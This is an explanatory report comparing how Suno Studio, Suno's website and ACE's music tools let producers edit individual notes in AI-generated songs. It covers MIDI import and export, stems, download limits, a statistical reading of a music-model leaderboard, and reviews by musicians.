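The new effects include compression, equalization, delay, distortion and reverb, and users can also describe an effect in words and have Studio build it. Effects change the sound without changing the notes, but they are useful after a note edit because a newly generated vocal may need reverb or a different tonal balance to match the old one.

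#### Finding the right beat

To change the third note of bar 5, a user needs Studio to mark where bar 5 starts. At launch, Suno warned that new audio sometimes fell slightly ahead of or behind the beat and advised users to check it against the metronome.

Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026), a release note from 8 October, announces better detection of the first beat in each new clip, particularly for unaccompanied vocals and other clips without a strong rhythm. This matters when turning audio into notes. If Studio placed the example bar one beat late, the singer's G would appear on the fourth beat instead of the third, and quantizing would align it to the wrong beat.

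The same update lets users drag an audio clip to stretch it to a different tempo. ACE Studio lacked this feature when Sound On Sound reviewed version 2.0. MIDI notes followed a tempo change, but existing audio clips didn't stretch to match.

### Getting MIDI out of a Suno song

Studio can transcribe audio into notes. When the user drags an audio clip onto a MIDI track, the notes appear on the piano roll, along with any transcription errors. Suno's guides to the feature include no accuracy figures.

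It is less clear whether Studio can export those notes as a MIDI file. Suno's *Exporting from Studio*, a guide to the version before 2.0, describes a "Get MIDI" command. The user splits a song into stems and clicks one, and Studio converts its audio to a standard MIDI file for 10 credits. But Suno's guide to Studio 2.0 mentions only audio exports. Users can export the full song, a selected range, or all the tracks as WAV or MP3 files, and individual stems as WAV.

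Some evidence suggests that "Get MIDI" is still available in 2.0. In August 2026, ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded a Suno text that lists MIDI export among Premier's features, but this doesn't confirm that the command works. A producer who needs the file can test the command with a one-month subscription before paying for a year.

"Get MIDI" may not export a user's corrections, because it creates the file from the notes it detects in a stem's audio. If the user transcribes a vocal, fixes six wrong notes on the piano roll and then runs "Get MIDI" on the original stem, the file may contain the same six errors. Suno doesn't document a way to download the corrected clip itself. If there is none, the corrections can be exported from Studio only as audio.

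One MIDI extraction costs 10 credits. Music Business Worldwide reported in August that Premier included 10,000 credits a month, so an extraction costs about three cents at the monthly price. The text that ConductAtlas recorded lists Premier's allowance as 2,000 songs a month, or five credits per song, so one extraction uses as many credits as two songs. A song with vocals, bass, guitar and keys would need four extractions.

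### Starting a song from a MIDI file

On 4 November 2026, Suno added MIDI input to the Create page of its main website, so users no longer need to open Studio to supply notes. They drag in a MIDI file and describe in words how closely the new song should follow it. For example, they can ask Suno to play every note exactly as written or to develop a short motif into something new.

Suno calls a MIDI file a more precise starting point than anything else it accepts. That is a reasonable claim about the input, since the software has to work out the pitches in a hummed tune, and a text prompt barely specifies a melody. The output may not be as precise, because at launch the feature worked only with v6-wild, a model that Suno promotes as less predictable than v6. No published test shows how many of the MIDI file's notes survive in the output, but the user could run the same surprising-note test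 as in ACE Music's Custom mode.

Matching words to notes is a bigger gap. At launch the feature ran in Simple mode, where the user gives a general description, while Suno's separate lyrics box is in Custom mode. Suno's example prompts are for an orchestra, a string quartet and a gospel choir with piano, and none specifies which words go on which notes. For the example bar, the user could ask in the description for "stay with me now" to be sung one syllable per note, but Suno doesn't explain whether the model will put "me" on the third note. The company plans to expand the MIDI features, so this may change.

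When a user uploads a MIDI file, the notes in that file exist before the audio does. If the user supplies a melody and Suno adds drums and bass, the drum and bass notes exist only in the recording. The user should keep the original MIDI file for later changes to the melody.

The user doesn't have to write the file either. A language model such as Claude could compose one with a short program, and the user could drag it onto the Create page. This comes close to ACE's medley demonstration.

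Suno's *MCP*, which was in early access in late 2026, connects such models to Suno more directly. MCP is a standard way to connect AI assistants to other software. Once Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini is connected, the user can make a song from the chat, paying with Suno credits, and find it in their Suno library. It is unclear whether the assistant can also send a MIDI file this way. If it can't, the user has to upload the file by hand each time the assistant corrects a note.

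### How the download limits affect editing

Suno limited downloads on 3 September 2026, six days before it released v6. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) describes the limits as a way to stop people from exporting music in bulk.

| Plan | Price per month | Song downloads | Suno Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 7 in total | No |
| Pro | $8–10 | 20 a month | No |
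| Premier | $24–30 | 60 a month | Yes, with no download limit |

A song and its stems count as one download, however many times the user downloads them. So a Pro subscriber who takes a song into a DAW as a dozen separate tracks has used one download. Tech Jack Solutions reported in June 2026, before v6, that Pro allowed up to 12 stems per song.

Editing can use up the download limit faster. Suno never overwrites the original song when a user remixes or extends it, so each edited version probably counts as a separate download, although the FAQ doesn't settle this. If so, a producer who compares three versions of every song in a DAW would run out partway through the seventh song. Users can save downloads by first choosing a favorite on Suno's website, where they can listen to as many versions as they like.

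ACE's Creator plan costs about the same as Suno's Pro, and 量子位 mentions no separate limit on downloads. When Suno announced the new rules, Pro came with 2,500 credits a month, enough for 500 songs at five credits each. That matches Creator's maximum, but a Suno subscriber can download only 20 of those songs without paying extra.

Studio avoids the limit but costs about three times as much as Pro. Producers who edit notes need Studio anyway for the piano roll, so the limit mainly affects people who regenerate songs on the website and do their detailed work in another DAW.

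### The one-bar edit in both systems

Suppose Suno v6 made the example bar from a text prompt, and the producer wants the same two changes: G to A in the melody, and C major to A minor in the piano. Suno's guides don't describe this exact job, but they document enough separate operations to put together a method:

1. Find the song in the library and choose Edit, then "Open in Studio".
2. Right-click the clip and choose "Split Stems" to get the vocal and the piano on separate tracks. Mute the full song.
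3. Drag the vocal clip onto a MIDI track, open the piano roll, and compare the transcribed notes with the recording.
4. Move the third note from G4 up two rows to A4. Do the same job on the piano's stem, raising its G3 to A3.
5. Ask for an audio cover of each MIDI clip and choose between the two takes that Studio provides.
6. Mute the old vocal and piano, balance the new tracks with the rest, and export them all.

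With ACE Music v1, the G and the C major chord should already be in the score. The user or an agent changes both, and the model makes a new recording. The press coverage doesn't show where on the website to do this. The process is documented for YuE2, where the user changes one line of text and runs the model again.

**Finding the note** is therefore easier with a score. In Suno Studio, the producer has to check the transcription by ear before editing anything.

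Suno Studio does better at **limiting what it regenerates**. It makes new audio for the vocal and the piano and leaves the drums and bass as they were. YuE2 regenerates the whole song, and it's unclear from the press coverage whether ACE Music v1 does too. Stems preserve the performance of every part the producer doesn't touch, which a score doesn't, but the composition that a score records has to be worked out from the sound.

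Suno Studio and YuE2 are both likely to make **unrequested changes**. A cover in Suno Studio may change the singer, and Suno doesn't explain how to keep the words aligned with the edited notes. The separated drum and bass tracks may also contain faint traces of the old voice. YuE2 may change the singer too, but its users at least have test results for how well it preserves the notes they didn't edit.

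Suno also has the advantage in **exporting to a DAW**. Premier subscribers can export every track as 32-bit, 48 kHz audio, which is what most producers want for mixing. It is unclear whether they can also export the corrected MIDI. ACE Music subscribers can download the song, but the press coverage mentions neither stems nor MIDI.

If only the melody needs to change, the producer may not need a transcription or a new performance. Suno's older export guide mentions a transpose setting for audio clips. If the producer can cut the half-second G into its own clip, raising that clip by two semitones would give an A in the original singer's voice. The joins might be audible, and pitch-correction software in another DAW would probably give a cleaner result. Starting a new recording in either system is a lot of work for one sung note.

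The piano chord needs note editing because only one of its three notes moves. Suno Studio has an advantage here because it can transcribe any audio clip, including a piano stem, while ACE Studio's Vocal to MIDI tool is for singing. ACE Studio has a chord track, but Sound On Sound found that changing a chord there doesn't alter the notes of the voices and instruments. A user who types "Am" still has to move the piano's G.

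### The tools side by side

Both companies have a website that makes songs and a program for detailed work, and the documented features belong to one or the other.

| | Suno website (v6) | Suno Studio 2.0 | ACE Music v1 (website) | ACE Studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDI in | Yes, since November 2026 | Yes; users can also record it | Not documented; Custom mode accepts a melody and chords | Yes, and MusicXML |
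| MIDI out | Not documented | From stems in the earlier version; unconfirmed for 2.0 | Not documented | Yes, from Vocal to MIDI |
| Where the notes come from | A file the user uploads; none with a song made from a prompt | The user, the chat bar or a transcription | A score the model writes before the audio | The user, an imported file or a transcription |
| Single-note edits | Only by changing the uploaded file and generating again | On a piano roll | The score is editable, but no editing screen is documented | On a piano roll, with lyrics and pronunciation |
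| Stems | Up to 12 on Pro, as of June 2026 | Yes | Not documented | Yes, with Stem Splitter |
| Language-model agents | Connector in early access | Built-in chat bar | Agents can write a score and have the model perform it | Coding agents can operate projects |
| Plan needed | Free for v6-mini; Pro or Premier for v6 and MIDI input | Premier, $24–30 a month | Free to make songs; Creator, $9.90 a month, to download them | Paid; from $149 a year in 2024 |

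A feature described as "not documented" may still exist. ACE Music has been covered in much less detail than Suno, whose help pages even list keyboard shortcuts.

### Where each is stronger

Suno is the better choice for someone who wants to change how a finished song sounds. Users can ask for a gospel choir in the chorus, a new word in the second verse or a different guitar part without knowing any notes. Studio also lets a producer replace a bad track while keeping the good ones, and it is better documented than anything ACE offers for generated songs. DoNews reports that Suno v6 was still first for instrumental music, with 1,148 points, on the quality ranking that made ACE famous.

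ACE's advantage is clearest when an edit affects several parts at once. If the example bar also had a guitar, a bass and two backing singers, changing C major to A minor in Suno Studio could mean transcribing, correcting and regenerating five or six stems, with a chance of a mistake in each. In a score, the user changes one chord symbol, and YuE2 usually follows it. This advantage also applies to moving a song to another key or rewriting the harmony of a whole chorus.

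ACE Studio is probably the strongest of the four tools for a sung melody with specific words, because it ties each syllable to a note. Suno Studio's piano roll is as good for moving notes, but the user must then ask a generator for a new performance, which may not put the words in the right places. ACE Studio's weakness is that it sings with its own voices, so it can't simply repair the original vocal in a generated song.

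A producer with an established DAW may also prefer ACE Studio, because ACE Bridge links it to the DAW. Suno states that Suno Studio doesn't sync directly with other DAWs. Users have to export the tracks, import them into the other DAW, and repeat both steps after each change in Suno Studio.

The two approaches can also be combined, since Suno accepts MIDI files from any source. A user who wants an editable score but prefers the sound of Suno's songs could generate the score with *YuE2*, correct it as text, convert it to MIDI, and upload the file for Suno to perform. The conversion would have to turn the chord symbols into notes, and the lyrics would have to go into the prompt. Nobody has published a test of this combination, and it depends on v6-wild following the notes it receives.

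## How have musicians, producers and reviewers received the editing tools?

Reviewers who worked with notes in ACE Studio liked the control it gave them but disagreed about how convincing its singers are. Reviewers of ACE Music v1 wrote about its finished songs. No producer's account of changing notes in one of those songs has turned up in the news or the music technology press, although forums and videos may contain some. Most reviewers of Suno Studio wrote before version 2.0 added a piano roll, so they could not edit notes in it.

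### ACE Music v1

量子位's reviewer wanted to know what someone with no knowledge of music theory or arranging could do with the model. The review starts by comparing songs that ACE Music v1 and Suno v6 made from the same three prompts, one each for math rock (rock with frequent changes of meter), K-pop and roots reggae. The reviewer found ACE's singing more natural, especially in the K-pop song, where the woman's voice was clear and her breathing smooth. Suno's voices seemed to float, as if under a layer of electronic sound. Three pairs of songs are too few to prove much, and the reviewer admits that some of the choices were very hard.

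On the ACE Music website, the reviewer gave only a rough description of the style and kept the better of the two songs generated each time. The foreign-language songs sounded right for their styles, though the reviewer concedes that a listener who doesn't know a language will miss mistakes in it. Unusual requests also went well, including a piece for African instruments, psychedelic space rock that reminded the reviewer of early Pink Floyd, and a solemn choir.

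Chinese was a stricter test because the reviewer could hear every slurred word. A fast rap with dense lyrics came out clearly, but the reviewer concluded that Chinese singing had more room for improvement than the foreign songs. The reviewer attributed this to a shortage of good recordings, the difficulty of matching lyrics to sound, and the tones of the language. Tones could also complicate note editing. The pitch of a Chinese syllable helps identify the word, so changing its note may make the lyric harder to understand. Nobody has published a test of this with ACE Music v1.

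The reviewer didn't change any notes. The only example of a score in the review is the medley that ACE's own team had Claude write.

DoNews' columnist, writing three days later, does not mention trying the model. The column's explanation of why users can't easily change notes in other generators matches 量子位's almost word for word. Neither writer describes editing a score, and the overlap means the two articles are not independent evidence that the score is easy to edit.

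Much of the other reaction was to the ranking. "R.I.P. Suno", wrote one user of X.

### The ranking that drew attention to ACE

The ranking comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains that an evaluator hears two tracks made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and chooses one. The company selects the evaluators. The public can also vote on its website, but those votes don't affect the scores. The company adjusts all the tracks to a similar loudness so that a model can't win just by being louder.

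A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns the votes into one score per model, choosing the scores that make the actual votes most probable. It can rank two models reliably even if listeners don't often compare them directly, because listeners also compare each with all the others. If listeners prefer model A to model B 60 percent of the time, and B to C 60 percent of the time, the method predicts that they will prefer A to C about 69 percent of the time.

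The company reports the results on a scale like Elo, the rating system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of votes for model A against model B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

where *R* is a model's score. ACE Music v1 has 1,160 points and Suno v6 has 1,144, so the exponent is −16/400, or −0.04. Ten to that power is about 0.912, and 1/1.912 is 0.523. Listeners should therefore prefer ACE's song in about 52.3 percent of comparisons. In a thousand pairs, that would be 523 wins for ACE and 477 for Suno.

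Other gaps on the list are much larger. Except for ACE's score, the figures below come from a version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* table that predates ACE's entry.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Expected share for the higher model |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 over Suno v6-mini | 12 | 51.7% |
| **ACE Music v1 over Suno v6** | **16** | **52.3%** |
| Suno v6 over Mureka V9.5 | 42 | 56.0% |
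| Suno v6 over Lyria 3.5 | 93 | 63.1% |
| Suno v6 over MiniMax Music 3.0 | 144 | 69.6% |
| Suno v6 over Melodia v3 | 180 | 73.8% |

ACE's lead over Suno's flagship is thus only slightly bigger than the flagship's lead over Suno's free model.

ACE's 16-point lead over Suno v6 is also within the margin of error. Suno v6's score of 1,144 is based on 3,037 votes and has a 95 percent margin of 18 points either way, so its interval runs from 1,126 to 1,162 and includes ACE's 1,160. ACE's score is uncertain too. If its margin is also 18 points and the errors are independent, the margin for the gap is √(18² + 18²), or about 25 points. The true gap could then be anything from 9 points in Suno's favor to 41 in ACE's, and listeners' preference for ACE anything from 49 to 56 percent. ACE's own margin may well be wider, because a new model enters the list after a minimum number of votes and its interval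 narrows as more come in.

With 52.3 percent of the votes, ACE would need about 1,800 direct comparisons with Suno v6 alone before the 95 percent interval excluded a tie.

Artificial Analysis treats gaps of this size cautiously, printing next to each score the range of ranks the model might actually hold. Suno v6 and v6-mini are 12 points apart, and each could be first or second. The ranges overlap for every pair of neighboring models less than 26 points apart, so ACE and Suno v6 would probably have shared first place by this method.

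DoNews' columnist first says that neither luck nor a fluctuation in the ranking explains ACE's win, but later says that its lead is slight and owes something to chance. The later statement is better, but ACE's 58-point lead over Mureka V9.5 is much harder to attribute to chance, so ACE does seem to belong at the top with Suno's models, even though it had never been on the list before. Suno v6 kept first place for songs without vocals, with 1,148 points.

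### Why the ranking doesn't cover editing

The evaluators hear only finished tracks. They don't see a score or compare a song before and after a correction. Artificial Analysis gives the models short prompts without any musical notes, and prompts from users are at most 200 characters long. The models also have to write the lyrics, so ACE's points partly reflect how well it writes them. A songwriter who brings a melody, chords and finished lyrics to Custom mode gives the model a different task.

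Evaluators can vote after ten seconds of each track, although a typical track lasts about three minutes, so they may vote before reaching the chorus. Planning a score may let a pattern from the verse return in the chorus, as it did in YuE2's example, but a listener has to hear both sections to notice.

*Music Arena* (2025), which proposes a public platform for comparing music generators, objects more broadly that listening studies put people in contrived situations, unlike those in which someone makes music for their own reasons. On its platform, everyday users would generate music for free with their own prompts in exchange for choosing between two results. That would be more realistic, but it would still measure a preference between finished songs, whereas a producer who wants an A on the third beat already has a song and knows what is wrong with it.

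In the ranking, ACE Music v1 at least matches Suno v6 with these listeners, which suggests that a model can write an editable score first without making the song less appealing. Experts clearly preferred Suno v6 to YuE2, which also writes a score first.

### ACE Studio

Reviewers John Walden and Sean Conran did work with notes in ACE Studio. Walden's *ACE Studio 2* appeared in Sound On Sound in March 2026, and Conran's *Review: ACE Studio 2.0* appeared in the Australian music magazine Mixdown that May. In the program they praised, the user supplies the melody.

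Conran values control most. He plays acoustic guitar and works with MIDI, and he expects experienced producers to dislike the idea of a synthetic singer. He does not enjoy generating a whole track in five seconds and then finding that the vocals don't suit it, which he calls "prompt-and-pray". He writes that ACE Studio preserves the musician's intention at each step. In one example, he split a long note in a string part, and the virtual player changed bow direction at the split, as a violinist might.

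Walden was just as pleased with the instruments, but he created his notes by singing an impression of a string or brass part and having the program convert the recording to MIDI. He then gave the notes to an AI instrument, and several of the performances were good enough to use. This method suits people who find it easier to sing a phrase than to draw its notes.

Conran and Walden differ on how **realistic** the voices can sound. Conran thinks a careful user can hide the synthesis well enough to "pass a Turing test", meaning that listeners would take the voice for a human one. Walden recommends the voices for hooks, backing vocals, harmonies and demos that show a real singer what to do, but he would decide case by case whether to use them for a finished lead vocal, depending on what the song is for. Their verdicts are closer than they sound, because Conran's depends on skilled use of the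 controls. Neither reviewer ran a blind test.

The editing tools seem to take modest effort for people who already produce music. Conran had a vocal line he liked within ten minutes. He writes that the program is designed for users who already know a DAW, and that they will learn it quickly. Walden became noticeably faster over about two weeks of occasional use, according to his notes on the audio examples for his 2024 review. He then added equalization, compression and reverb or delay to the vocals, so the polished results in those examples didn't come from ACE Studio alone.

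Newcomers may have more trouble. 硅星人's reviewer found the interface plain, with the instructions behind a small icon in a corner. Guo Jing, ACE's chief executive, agreed that the product isn't self-explanatory, although he built the company on the idea that tools should adapt to people.

硅星人's reviewer nevertheless praised the precise control and the immediate response to corrections. The response may not always be immediate, since Conran found that the wait depended on his connection and hardware. The review appeared with an interview in which Guo promoted a new product, so it is weaker evidence than the two magazine reviews.

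#### The feature Walden missed

Walden was less impressed by the program's song generator. He found its songs fairly generic, like most AI music, and better in some genres than others. A tool for reworking existing music in a new style gave mixed results and often stopped with an error message.

Walden's main complaint was that ACE Studio generated a song's vocal as audio inside the mix, without using the program's own singers. He called this "the missing link" and wanted the generator to offer a vocal made from MIDI instead, so that he could correct the melody, change the words or choose another singer with tools the program already had.

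ACE Studio did come with something similar, a catalog of ready-made song kits. A typical kit has an audio backing track and a MIDI vocal part, so the user can edit every sung note and swap the voice. But the user has to start from a song in the catalog.

The musical score that ACE Music v1 writes could provide most of what Walden asked for, if users can open it in ACE Studio with the lyrics attached. His review is the clearest evidence that a working musician wanted this before ACE could advertise a ranking.

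#### Paid performers

Both magazine reviewers count ACE Studio's treatment of performers in its favor. Walden thinks paying them answers copyright criticism of the program. Conran adds that they receive credit, royalties and lifetime access to the software. Neither reviewer says how much performers are paid or quotes one, so readers have to rely largely on the company's account.

Conran's description covers ACE Studio's voices and instruments, but not the recordings ACE used to train ACE Music v1. A musician who chooses ACE Studio for ethical reasons would have to ask about those recordings separately.

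#### Paying customers

Sales are another indication of what musicians think. When ACE Studio first went on sale, its revenue fell at one point to a few hundred dollars a day, according to 量子位. The team went to trade shows in North America, talked to producers, and reworked the prices and the workflow. By October 2026, 硅星人 reports, ACE had 100,000 paying users and monthly revenue of $2 million, an average of $20 per user. That is in line with the $16.58 to $22 a month that Sound On Sound listed for ACE Studio's two versions in March.

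硅星人 also names the film composer Hans Zimmer and the producers Teddy Riley and Martin Garrix as users of ACE's products, but doesn't say what they use them for. Some customers may pay for ACE Studio for the stem splitter or the choir voices and rarely edit notes, so neither the sales nor the list of well-known users shows how many people value the piano roll.

Walden's own reservations include the lack of a free trial, although buyers can get their money back within seven days.

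### Suno Studio

Dubspot reports that Suno expected to retire the first version of Studio, which had no piano roll, in early September 2026. So the early reviews describe a program that users probably can't open anymore, though some of their complaints are about more than the missing piano roll.

Jarkko Sakkinen wrote the harshest review, in a post on a social network for Linux kernel developers. He tried Studio as someone who composes and arranges, and called it a complete joke. He thought it might do for a wedding song with the couple's names in the lyrics, but that a musician who knew what the song should be would get nowhere with it. He considered BandLab, another browser-based DAW, far better at ordinary DAW work.

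He complained that Studio had no MIDI clips except as exports, though he could imagine a useful AI feature that worked from a musician's MIDI edits. The exports didn't interest him because he could already work out by ear any notes he liked. In principle, the piano roll in version 2.0 addresses this complaint.

It does not address his other objection, that the generated clips were poor and that Splice, a library of recorded samples, already met his needs. He also claimed that nobody wants to pay for AI products, which is hard to reconcile with ACE's sales.

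Reviewers who liked the first version wanted different things from it. In TechRadar's *I tried Suno Studio the new platform that mixes AI music generation*, the reviewer swapped drum stems, cut a track of effects and found the work easy. The review counts not needing to know MIDI as an advantage. Sakkinen and TechRadar's reviewer agree about what Studio lacked, but only Sakkinen, a musician who wanted to edit notes, minded. TechRadar's reviewer recommends Studio for a "tune-up" but wouldn't choose it as a composer.

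Marcus Schmahl, writing for the music technology site Gearnews, was enthusiastic about the idea behind Studio. In an ordinary DAW, the musician has to supply audio, MIDI or samples, while Studio can generate the material and then regenerate parts of it. He thinks this can free people from fixed habits. His argument is about how musicians find ideas, so it isn't evidence that they can correct a single wrong note.

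*Suno AI Review 2026* gives a more divided account, by a musician who used Suno for about three months, first on the free plan, then on Pro and finally in Studio. The musician began reluctantly, because typing a prompt seemed to skip the slow, frustrating work that made music worth doing, and that feeling never went away. The musician found Suno helpful for some things and hollow for others, and still limits their reliance on it. Conran was similarly suspicious of AI at first but came to like ACE Studio, where he still had to shape the vocal line himself.

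Much less opinion has been published on the note editing in version 2.0. Dubspot's article is based on Suno's official pages, not on using the program, though it does point out that Suno hasn't published how often new audio falls off the beat. The many requests for MIDI show that users wanted a piano roll. Whether the new one satisfies a musician like Sakkinen depends mostly on how Suno's generator renders the corrected notes, and no musician has yet published a careful account of that.
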